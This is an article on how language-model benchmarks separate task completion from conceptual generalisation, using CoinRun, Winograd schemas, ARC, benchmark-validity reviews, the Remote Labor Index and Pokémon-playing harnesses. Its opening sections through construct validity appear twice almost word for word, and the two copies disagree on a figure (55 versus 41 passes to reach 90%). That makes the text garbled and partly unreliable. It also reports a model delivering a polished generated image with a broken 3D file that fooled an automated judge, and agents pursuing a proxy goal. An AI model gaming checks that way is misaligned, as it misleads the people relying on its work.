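# Task completion and conceptual generalisation in language-model benchmarks, with evidence from games

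## What a completion score measures and what a concept test measures

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) with one another and with people. Many benchmarks produce a completion score, which depends only on whether the model finished the task or how far it got, such as winning a game or clearing six levels out of ten. Others test whether the model can apply the concept behind the task, meaning a rule or category that holds across many situations that look different, such as "this action rotates the object". Researchers usually test this by keeping the rule and changing surface features such as colours, layout or wording. A model that still acts correctly has shown conceptual generalisation.

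Games are useful for comparing the two kinds of test because they have explicit rules and a definite end, and researchers can easily change their surface features.

A model may complete a task through a shortcut, meaning a way of scoring well that does not use the concept the testers had in mind. It may also have the concept but fail because it misread the screen, ran out of moves, or had an inadequate harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory, provides tools and carries out its actions. Changing the harness can change the same model's score.

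### The coin at the end of the level

The simplest example of a shortcut comes from neural networks that predate today's language-model agents. They learned a video game from raw pixels by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Their scores are no guide to what a 2026 model can do, but the logic of the example still applies.

CoinRun is a simple platform game in the style of Sonic. A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and collects a single coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a test of generalisation. A program builds each level from a seed number, so researchers can make as many levels as they like, train an agent on some and test it on others. An agent that has memorised a fixed sequence of button presses will soon fail on a level it wasn't trained on.

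But the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, in both training and testing. A perfect score on fresh levels is therefore equally consistent with the agent having learned to "get the coin" or to "run to the end", and testing it on more levels from the same generator could not show which it had learned.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated getting the coin from reaching the end of the level by moving the coin. They trained agents with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels where it lay at a random reachable spot. These levels were out-of-distribution, meaning that they were unlike the examples the agents had trained on. The agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles competently, so the difficulty of the altered levels doesn't explain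 why they missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and reported the same behaviour.

The agents could learn to find the coin when its position varied during training. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In the replication, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level. The original failure therefore reflected what those agents had learned from those levels, not a limit of the method.

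In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. This is an error only if the testers wanted it to find lines, because "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the diagonal line" fit the training mazes equally well. Whoever designs a concept test has to decide which rule counts as correct, and a model that fails may have learned a different rule that fit all its training data.

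### How much a pass is worth

In the coin example, the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how much more often a system with the concept would pass than a system with only a shortcut. The likelihood ratio for a pass is the first system's pass rate divided by the second's, and the ratio for a fail is the first system's failure rate divided by the second's. A ratio near 1 means the result is almost no evidence either way. The percentages below are invented.

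| Test (invented numbers) | Pass rate with the concept | Pass rate with a shortcut | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar game | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Altered game | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| Altered game, poor harness | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the concept. A pass on the familiar game raises their estimate to 51%, while a pass on the altered game raises it to 90%. They would need 55 passes in a row on the familiar game to reach 90%, assuming each pass is independent evidence, and repeated runs of one model on one game rarely are.

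The bottom row covers the opposite mistake. Suppose the harness garbles part of the screen, so that even a model with the concept passes only 30% of the time. A fail then lowers the undecided person's estimate that the model has the concept only from 50% to 44%. Someone who takes that fail as proof that the model lacks the concept makes about as big a mistake as someone who infers understanding from a pass on the familiar game.

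Nobody knows these percentages for a real model, but test designers can often estimate the shortcut column by working out how well a player would do without the concept. Langosco and colleagues did this by computing how often an agent would bump into the coin if the coin were invisible. This happens surprisingly often, because the coin is frequently on the agent's way. In a later rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Collecting the moved coin on any single level is therefore weak evidence, since even a perfect coin-seeker would do it only 1.8 times as often as the baseline. The rate over many levels matters, and the agent's was 3.63 percentage points higher than the baseline's. *CoinRun* suggests that the agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting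 stuck.

The same method works on text. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2011 test of common sense, the test-taker must decide which of two things a pronoun refers to. In one pair of sentences, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. The testers hoped that only a reader who knows about trees and roofs could answer. But people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can pick the right answer from word statistics alone. Ananya describes in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* how Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked this in 2021. They altered the sentences until they made no sense and gave them to RoBERTa, an early language model that had sometimes scored above 80% on the real test. It still got at least 60% right, compared with 50% for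 guessing, so part of its original score must have come from something other than common sense. RoBERTa is old now, but it is still just as useful to remove the information a concept depends on and measure how much the score drops.

A pass can also lose its value through contamination, the presence of test items or close relatives of them in a model's training data. An altered game belongs in the second row of the table only while it is unfamiliar. Once its solution has spread across the web and into training data, a model without the concept can pass from memory, and the ratio falls back towards 1. The standard defence is a held-out set, a group of test items that the testers keep from the developers of the systems under test. This works well against memorisation, but not against a shortcut that works on every item, including the held-out ones. In CoinRun, for example, the agents had never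 seen the test levels, but running right worked on all of them.

### Skill, and what it cost to acquire

A completion score also leaves out how the system acquired its skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the ARC grid puzzles, the software engineer and AI researcher François Chollet makes this his central concern. He argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by giving the system prior knowledge or experience. A programmer who understands a game can write a good strategy into the software, which then plays well without having learned anything. Similarly, enough training data can cover nearly every situation the test will present, so a system can score highly without having to handle anything new.

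Chollet's alternative is to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. Intelligence, on this definition, is skill-acquisition efficiency over some range of tasks, taking account of the system's priors, its experience and how hard the generalisation is. Chollet also gives a long formula in terms of algorithmic information theory. Stripped of its weights, it averages a fraction over the tasks in the range:

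$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is large when the solution a system needs at test time differs a lot from the one that would have been enough in training. Two players who finish the same new game get the same completion score, even if one needed ten minutes of practice and the other needed a hundred thousand levels, the number the agent in the 2023 CoinRun rerun trained on. Their scores on Chollet's measure would be very different.

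Learning quickly is evidence that a learner has a concept, because someone who has the rule needs fewer examples than someone who is building up a list of cases. But a slow learner can still end up with exactly the right rule, and a fast one may have made a lucky first guess or met something similar before. The inference is therefore only as reliable as the tester's knowledge of what the learner already knew. Developers of language models seldom publish their training data in full, so testers mostly have to guess at this. Chollet's practical answer was to build puzzles that rely only on knowledge close to what people have innately, and to require that the puzzles be new to the developers as well as to the system, since developers who know the puzzles in advance can prepare the system for them.

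### Construct validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before computer scientists did, because they can't directly observe traits like extraversion either. They say a good test needs construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the property it is meant to measure. A driving test in an empty car park may be fair and repeatable but still have poor construct validity as a test of driving in traffic.

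In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much attention benchmark designers pay to this. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024 and selected the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed these papers using a common questionnaire.

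Most of the papers (78.2%) define what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) are contested. Just over half the papers (53.4%) present any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a two-point lead is meaningful. Most (81.3%) score at least some answers by exact match, which is close to a pure completion score because the right string earns the point however the model arrived at it.

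Convenience sampling, where designers take items from whatever source is at hand, appears in 27.0% of the benchmarks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score doesn't show how it would do on the same problems with harder numbers, even though the mathematical concepts would be identical. The easy numbers play the same role as the coin's position at the end of the level, and the setters chose them without language models in mind.

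The review's percentages are approximate, because agreement was only moderate when a second expert coded a sample of 46 papers (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, which now include some of the most prominent ones. I would be surprised if those benchmarks were much better overall, but I can't confirm that from the review.

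## What a completion score measures and what a concept test measures

Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare language models with one another and with people. Many benchmarks produce a completion score, which measures only whether the model finished the task or how far it got, such as winning a game or clearing six levels out of ten. Others test for the concept behind the task, meaning a rule or category that holds across many situations that look different, such as "this action rotates the object". To do this, researchers usually keep the rule but change the colours, layout or wording, and check whether the model still acts correctly. If it does, it has shown conceptual generalisation.

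Games are useful for comparing the two kinds of test because they have explicit rules and a definite end, and a researcher can easily change a game's appearance without changing its rules.

Task completion is an imperfect sign that a model has the concept being tested. A model may finish a task through a shortcut, a way of scoring well that does not use the concept the testers had in mind. A model that has the concept may still fail because it misread the screen, ran out of moves, or had a faulty harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory, offers tools and carries out its actions. Changing the harness can change the same model's score.

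### The coin at the end of the level

The simplest example of a shortcut predates today's language-model agents and comes from neural networks that learned a video game from raw pixels by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Their scores are too old to indicate what a 2026 model can do, but the same logic applies to current models.

The game is CoinRun, a simple platform game in the style of Sonic. A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and collects a single coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a test of generalisation. A program builds each level from a seed number, so researchers can make as many levels as they like, train an agent on some and test it on others. Testing on new levels guards against memorisation, because an agent that has stored a fixed sequence of button presses will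 soon fail on a level it has never met.

The coin, however, was at the right-hand end of every training and test level. A perfect score on new levels is therefore equally consistent with "get the coin" and "run to the end", and testing on more levels from the same generator could not distinguish between them.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated them by moving the coin. They trained agents with the coin in its usual place and then tested them on levels where it lay at a random reachable spot. These levels were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples the agents had trained on. The agents generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. If they had died at the first obstacle, the experiment would have shown only that the altered levels were too hard. *Goal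 Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same behaviour in a repeat of the experiment.

The agents could learn to pursue the coin when its position varied during training. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In the replication, an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then cope with coins placed anywhere. The original failure therefore reflected what those agents had learned from those levels and does not show a limit of the method.

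Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is an error only if the testers wanted it to seek lines, because the training mazes fit "go to the yellow thing" exactly as well as "go to the diagonal line". Whoever designs a concept test has to decide which rule counts as correct, and a model that fails may have learned a different rule that fit everything it had seen.

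### How much a pass is worth

A tester needs to know how much more often a system with the concept would pass than a system with only a shortcut. Dividing the first pass rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio for a pass, and dividing the failure rates in the same order gives the ratio for a fail. A ratio near 1 means the result provides almost no evidence either way. The percentages in this table are invented.

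| Test (invented numbers) | Pass rate with the concept | Pass rate with a shortcut | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar game | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Altered game | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| Altered game, poor harness | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the concept. A pass on the familiar game raises their estimate to about 51%, while a pass on the altered game raises it to 90%. They would need 41 passes in a row on the familiar game to reach 90%, and even that assumes each pass is independent evidence, which is rarely true of repeated runs of one model on one game.

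The bottom row covers the opposite mistake, which is to take a fail as proof that the model lacks the concept. In this row, even a model with the concept passes only 30% of the time, perhaps because the harness garbles part of the screen. A fail then lowers the undecided person's confidence that the model has the concept only from 50% to 44%, so taking it as proof is about as wrong as inferring understanding from a pass on the familiar game.

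Nobody knows these percentages for a real model, but test designers can often estimate the shortcut column by working out how well a player would do without the concept. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to compute how often an agent would bump into the coin while ignoring it. In a later rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is frequently on the way. Picking up the moved coin on a single level is therefore weak evidence that the agent was seeking it, since even a perfect coin-seeker would do so only 1.8 times as often as the baseline. The rate over many levels is more useful, but the agent was only 3.63 percentage points ahead, and it may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

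The same control works on text: remove what the concept needs and measure how much of the score remains. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense from 2011, the reader has to decide which of two things a pronoun refers to. In one pair of sentences, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. The testers hoped that answering would require knowledge of trees and roofs, but people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so word statistics alone are enough to find the answer. Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked this in 2021. They altered the sentences until they made no sense and gave them to RoBERTa, an early language model that had sometimes scored above 80% on the real test.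 It still got at least 60% right, where guessing would give 50%, so part of the original score must have come from something other than common sense. RoBERTa is old now, but the control is still as useful.

Contamination, the presence of test items or close relatives of them in a model's training data, can also weaken the evidence from a pass. A pass on an altered game is strong evidence only until the game's solution spreads across the web and into training data. After that, a model without the concept can pass from memory, and the ratio falls back towards 1. The standard defence is a held-out set, a group of test items that testers keep from the developers of the systems under test. This works well against memorisation but does not protect against a shortcut that works on every item, including the secret ones. The CoinRun agents had never seen the original test levels, and running right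 worked on all of them.

### Skill, and what it cost to acquire

A completion score also doesn't show how the system acquired its skill. Chollet (2019) focuses on this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the ARC grid puzzles. He argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in prior knowledge or supplying enough training data. A programmer who understands a game can write a good strategy into the software, which then plays well without having learned anything. Training data can also cover nearly every situation in the test, so a system can score highly without handling anything new.

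Chollet's alternative is to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and how hard the generalisation is. The paper gives a long formula for this in terms of algorithmic information theory. Stripped of its weights, it averages a fraction over the tasks in the range:

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

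Generalisation difficulty is high when the solution a system needs at test time differs a lot from the one that would have sufficed in training. Two players who finish the same new game get the same completion score. Chollet's measure gives them very different scores if one needed ten minutes of practice and the other needed a hundred thousand levels, the number that the agent in the 2023 CoinRun rerun trained on.

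How quickly a player learns is related to whether it has a concept, but the two are not the same. A slow learner can end up with exactly the right rule, and a fast one may have made a lucky first guess or met something similar before. Quick learning is evidence for a concept because a player who has the rule needs fewer examples than one who is building up a list of cases, but that inference is only as good as the tester's knowledge of what the player already knew. Developers of language models seldom publish the training data in full, so testers mostly have to guess at this. Chollet's response was to build puzzles that rely only on knowledge close to what people have innately, and to require that the puzzles be new to the developers as well as to the system, since a developer who knows them in advance can prepare the system for them.

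### Construct validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before computer scientists did, because they can't directly observe traits like extraversion either. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A driving test in an empty car park may be fair and repeatable but still have poor construct validity as a test of driving in traffic.

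To find out how much attention benchmark designers pay to this, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, selected 445 papers from 46,114 published at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. Each selected paper introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one, and 29 experts reviewed them using a common questionnaire.

Most of the papers (78.2%) define what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested. Just over half the papers (53.4%) present evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in the rest a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead could be due to chance. At least some answers are scored by exact match in 81.3% of the papers. This method measures completion almost purely, because the right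 string earns the point however the model arrived at it.

Bean and colleagues also found that 27.0% of the benchmarks use convenience sampling, where the designers take items from readily available sources. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on the same problems with harder arithmetic, although the concepts would be identical. AIME's easy numbers are much like CoinRun's coin, a regularity that every item shares and that nobody meant to test.

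The percentages are best treated as approximate. When a second expert coded a sample of 46 papers, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, and everything from the last two years.

Two of the checks that psychologists use apply directly to concept tests. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests for the same property, and discriminant validity if they agree less closely with tests for other properties. For example, models that do well on a puzzle benchmark for understanding rotation should also do well on a rotation test with quite different pictures. If the benchmark scores correlate as closely with scores on a test of reading small print in images, the benchmark may mainly be measuring how well models read images.

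The discriminant check is hard for language-model benchmarks to pass because bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so nearly all benchmarks correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines this problem in factor models, which psychologists use to extract human abilities from test scores and researchers have applied to benchmark results. The "ability" these models extract is often little more than a proxy for the language model's size. Kearns builds size into the statistical model explicitly, and on a large set of leaderboard results this predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an earlier method. This suggests that a correlation between scores on two "reasoning" benchmarks is weak evidence that both measure reasoning.

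### When finished work is the point

Chollet accepts that task performance is the right measure when people only want the system to do the task as specified. For example, a client who orders a floor plan needs the plan and doesn't care whether the draughtsman has the concept of a wall.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. Each project comes with the brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 projects private as a held-out set.

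When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest on the index up to then. The model ran in a stronger harness that included a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

An employer can use the automation rate without any theory of what the model has learned. If the 240 projects are a fair sample of the work, the employer can use the rate to predict how the model will do on the next project of the same kind, even if it relies on shortcuts. This is a serious advantage over concept tests. But the prediction depends on the sample, and the index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes work that involves dealing with a client during the project.

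A test can also measure completion itself badly if its judge misses shortcuts. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a malformed 3D model. A human evaluator who opens the 3D file sees the problem. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built and calibrated on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

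How finished the work is also matters. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Work that earns two-thirds of the points on a rubric can be far from acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues had also found that a deliverable could satisfy a detailed rubric and still fall short of professional standards, so they stopped using detailed rubrics.

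Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, take the case for performance further. They would stop trying to measure "intelligence" at all, since nobody agrees on what it is and since models that do better on ARC puzzles are not reliably the ones that people prefer in use. They propose measuring generality, which they first define as a model's expected performance over an environment of tasks:

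$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ is the distribution from which the tasks come. The paper then points out that two models with the same average can differ in ways that would matter to an employer, since one might fail only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. It therefore adds a second quantity, $\Gamma$, which is high when a model's successes cluster within a narrow band of difficulty and low when they scatter.

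$\Gamma$ makes sense only alongside a measure of how far up the difficulty scale a model gets. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond is better than one that stops at difficulty 1, yet its $\Gamma$ is about 1.2, compared with about 3.5 for the weaker model.

The bigger difficulty is choosing the tasks in $Q$. If $Q$ contains only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, the agent that runs right scores as well as one that looks for coins. If levels with the coin elsewhere are added, the right-running agent's score falls. Dhar and colleagues reasonably ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but someone still has to decide which unfamiliar tasks to include. The designers of a concept test face the same decision.

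## Pokémon: finishing a well-known game with outside help

Pokémon games have become a popular test of whether a language model can finish a long task. The player walks around a fictional region, catches creatures and uses them to battle other trainers. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders. A player with all eight badges can challenge the Elite Four, four strong trainers fought in a row, and then the Champion. Beating the Champion completes the main story. Most early runs used Pokémon Red or Blue, two nearly identical games from 1996. Walkthroughs for them are common online, so a model's training data probably contains the solution to every puzzle.

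Anthropic began promoting Pokémon as a benchmark in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran a livestream called Claude Plays Pokémon in which the model played Red. On 28 March Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, began a similar stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Blue. Gemini beat the Champion on 2 May after 813 hours, and Google described the run in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Red that August in 6,470 steps.

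People following these runs counted badges, or smaller milestones such as reaching a town or obtaining a key item. Once models began to finish the game, people focused on how many hours or steps they took. Badges, milestones and the final battle all measure completion. Hours and steps measure speed as well, but they don't show how the model knew what to do.

### One turn in Gemini's harness

Each turn starts with a screenshot. Zhang's program draws a grid over it and adds text from the game's working memory, such as the player's position and the team's condition. The text matters more than the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble reading the Game Boy screen, and it played about as well when Zhang removed all images for part of the game.

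The program also keeps a map. For each tile the player explores, it records the coordinates, the type (grass, water, a tree the player can cut down) and the number of visits. It labels exits to other areas and leaves unexplored ground blank. Gemini has instructions to explore.

Gemini then chooses button presses or hands the problem to one of two helpers, both copies of Gemini with specialised instructions. The pathfinder plans a route by simulating a search algorithm in its reasoning and checking the result against the map. Its longest routes were 150 actions long. The boulder strategist does the same for puzzles in which the player pushes rocks onto switches. Zhang added it after Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the last dungeon, and was making slow progress on the others.

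A game this long produces far more text than the model can use at once, so the harness summarises the record of play every 100 turns and condenses those summaries every 1,000. Gemini keeps a list of current goals. Every 25 turns, another copy of the model, called Guidance Gemini, reviews recent play, points out mistakes and suggests what to do next.

Zhang built the harness, although Gemini wrote most of the instructions for the two helpers. On the project's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang reports intervening occasionally during the first run but giving no walkthroughs, except for a hint that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. So Zhang decided what to record, when to review it and which puzzles needed a specialist, while Gemini had to work out the routes and the boulder moves. Some other harnesses use an ordinary search program even for route-finding.

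### Why the completion times cannot be compared

In April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far in Pokémon as Claude, in about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's 215,000. But the two models had different help, as *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* pointed out at the time. The table compares their harnesses with a minimal one that Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Continual Harness*.

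| | Claude, April 2025 | Gemini, April to May 2025 | Minimal harness, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with overlay, some game memory | Screenshot with overlay, more detailed text labels | Screenshot and text map of nearby tiles |
| Map of explored areas | None | Text map that fills in during play | None |
| Path-finding | Tool that walks to a chosen square on the screen | Copy of Gemini that plans long routes | None |
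| Notes and summaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Critic | Second copy of Claude | Second copy of Gemini | None |

The difference in the path-finding row could alone account for a large gap in speed. Gemini's helper could plan a route across everything the player had explored, while Claude's tool could plan only to the edge of the screen, so Claude had to find its own way around larger obstacles. Zhang answered "Better framework, in my opinion" when a Reddit user asked why Gemini had done so much better.

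Gemini's two runs are also hard to compare. The second took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first, but it used a newer version of the model and a finished harness, whereas Zhang kept changing the harness throughout the first run. Google also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, in the same harness, and it progressed more slowly, which is some evidence about the models themselves. Later work on ARC-AGI-3 makes such controlled comparisons more systematically.

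The units also differ, with Gemini's times in hours and GPT-5's record in steps. Developers also define a step differently. If one harness allows one button press per step and another accepts a list of presses, a walk of twelve tiles takes twelve steps in the first and one in the second. Karten, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by counting every button press, however the model groups them.

Even with a shared definition of finishing, which run ranks higher can depend on whether time or steps are counted. *The PokeAgent Challenge* reports a 2025 competition in which teams raced to beat the first gym leader in the 2004 game Pokémon Emerald. The winning team, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds using 1,608 steps. Another team, Deepest, came fifth by time but needed only 649 steps. Heatz used a language model to write scripts for parts of the route, then trained a small, fast neural network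 on them, while Deepest used a slower model to decide what to do at each step.

Completion times also depend on luck. When Karten and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly over the same stretch of Emerald in the same harness, it took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Most of the well-known full-game results come from a single run, so a twofold difference between two of them could be due to chance even if everything else were equal.

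### Recalling the game

A model that remembers a walkthrough doesn't have to work out where to go next. Guidance Gemini's suggestions included what Zhang called a "Walkthrough", which it generated from training data and often got wrong.

The most detailed evidence of recall comes from Claude Fable 5, which played FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, in 2026. In *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze repeated the run as far as the first badge and read the model's reasoning. Early in the game, the player has to fetch a parcel for a character called Professor Oak. The model had written down the city to visit, the person to talk to and the item to collect by the time it was still 141 turns away from receiving the parcel. On a later route, it recognised a trainer from his well-known line about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he had.

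Recalling facts about a game can also mislead a model. At one point in Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the FireRed and LeafGreen remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Blue, spent many hours looking for the Tea. A model with no knowledge of the remakes couldn't have made this mistake, and one learning from the game in front of it would probably have given up sooner.

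For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Google reports that this seemed to prevent several errors like the Tea one, but may also have deprived Gemini of useful knowledge in a few critical places. The instruction is a weak control because a model can't be relied on to ignore what it remembers when told to.

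Whether recall counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether a model can carry out a long plan may not mind that the plan came from a fan site. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues argue that turning stored facts into thousands of good decisions is very different from answering questions about them, and the early runs support this. Plenty of guides explain the way through Mt. Moon, an early cave, but *on getting unstuck* reports that several versions of Claude never got past it. In one attempt Claude concluded that it had to let all its Pokémon faint repeatedly to escape. Finishing the game therefore takes more than remembering a walkthrough, but recall still removes much of what a player would have to discover in an unfamiliar game.

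### Relying on the harness

In March 2026, *The PokeAgent Challenge* reported that leading models with no harness completed effectively 0% of the section of Pokémon Emerald it tested. They wandered, repeated actions that had already failed and got stuck in conversations. General-purpose coding harnesses such as Claude Code also failed to keep the models working steadily towards the goal, although the same models succeeded in a harness built for Pokémon.

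These failures are poor evidence that the models lacked a concept. In 2025, without a carefully tuned harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all struggled to leave the hero's bedroom, the first room of Pokémon Red, but this is no reason to think they didn't know what a door was. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* suggests that poor vision might be the main obstacle, which is consistent with Gemini's ability to play about as well without images.

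### Learning rules during play

The clearest example of Gemini using a rule in a new situation resulted from a fault in the harness. On the Cycling Road in Blue, a slope keeps pushing the player south. Gemini got stuck on a tile blocked on every side except the north, and escaping on foot would have required faster button presses than the harness allowed. After four hours of trying other things, it used Fly, a move that carries the player to any town already visited. Google notes that this situation can't arise in normal play, so no walkthrough could have contained the answer.

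This is good evidence that Gemini could apply what it knew about Fly somewhere new, but weaker evidence that it learned anything, because every guide explains what Fly does. Four hours is also long enough for a player to find the right answer by eliminating the wrong ones.

An example from Pokémon Crystal looks more like learning. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits in a lighthouse floor as dangerous. When it ran out of safer ideas, it stepped into one and went on to clear the tower. Its initial caution suggests that it wasn't remembering the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same harness, kept returning to its mistaken assumptions and took 16,403 turns to get the associated badge.

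Models can also store what they learn in the harness. In the later Gemini runs, Zhang removed the specialist helpers and gave the model general tools for writing notes, code and instructions for its own helpers. In Crystal, it wrote out a truth table to solve a puzzle with several switches. Karten, Zhang and colleagues then automated the improvement of the harness by having a second copy of the model periodically read the recent play and edit the notes, instructions and code. On Pokémon Red, agents that started with material from an earlier run and kept refining it needed fewer button presses to reach every milestone than agents that started from nothing.

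But the earlier run was on the same game, so the saved material could be general rules, such as how to walk around a wall, or facts about one map. Loading the material from Red into a run of Emerald would help tell these apart, since the two games share many rules but have different maps.

### The record in 2026

The best models now need much less help than they did in 2025.

| Date | Model | Game finished | Help |
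|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Text map, two specialist helpers, critic |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | A different harness from Gemini's |
| August 2025 | Gemini | Yellow Legacy, hard mode | General tools for building its own helpers |
| November 2025 | Gemini | Crystal | General tools for building its own helpers |
| 2026 | Claude | Red | A reduced version of the 2025 harness |
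| By June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots and a minimal set of tools |

Claude finished Pokémon Red more than a year after its first attempt. A comment under *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* lists help that the harness no longer provided, including the critic and the hints for understanding the screen. Much of the improvement therefore came from better models.

Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had completed a Pokémon game "with vision alone", whereas earlier Claude models had needed a complex harness. IBTimes UK's *Claude Fable 5 Is Free Until 22 June* describes the set-up as raw screenshots with a minimal set of tools. In qingze's partial replication, the model reached the first badge under the same conditions, though it used the recalled knowledge described above.

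Results for Emerald show how much a little help can do. Two months after *The PokeAgent Challenge* reported scores of about 0%, Karten and colleagues reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98% of 31 milestones, which run up to the third gym, in their minimal harness. That harness still gave the model a text map of the tiles around the player, taken from the game's memory. With the self-editing harness, the model reached every milestone, and the median cost fell from $215 to $130.

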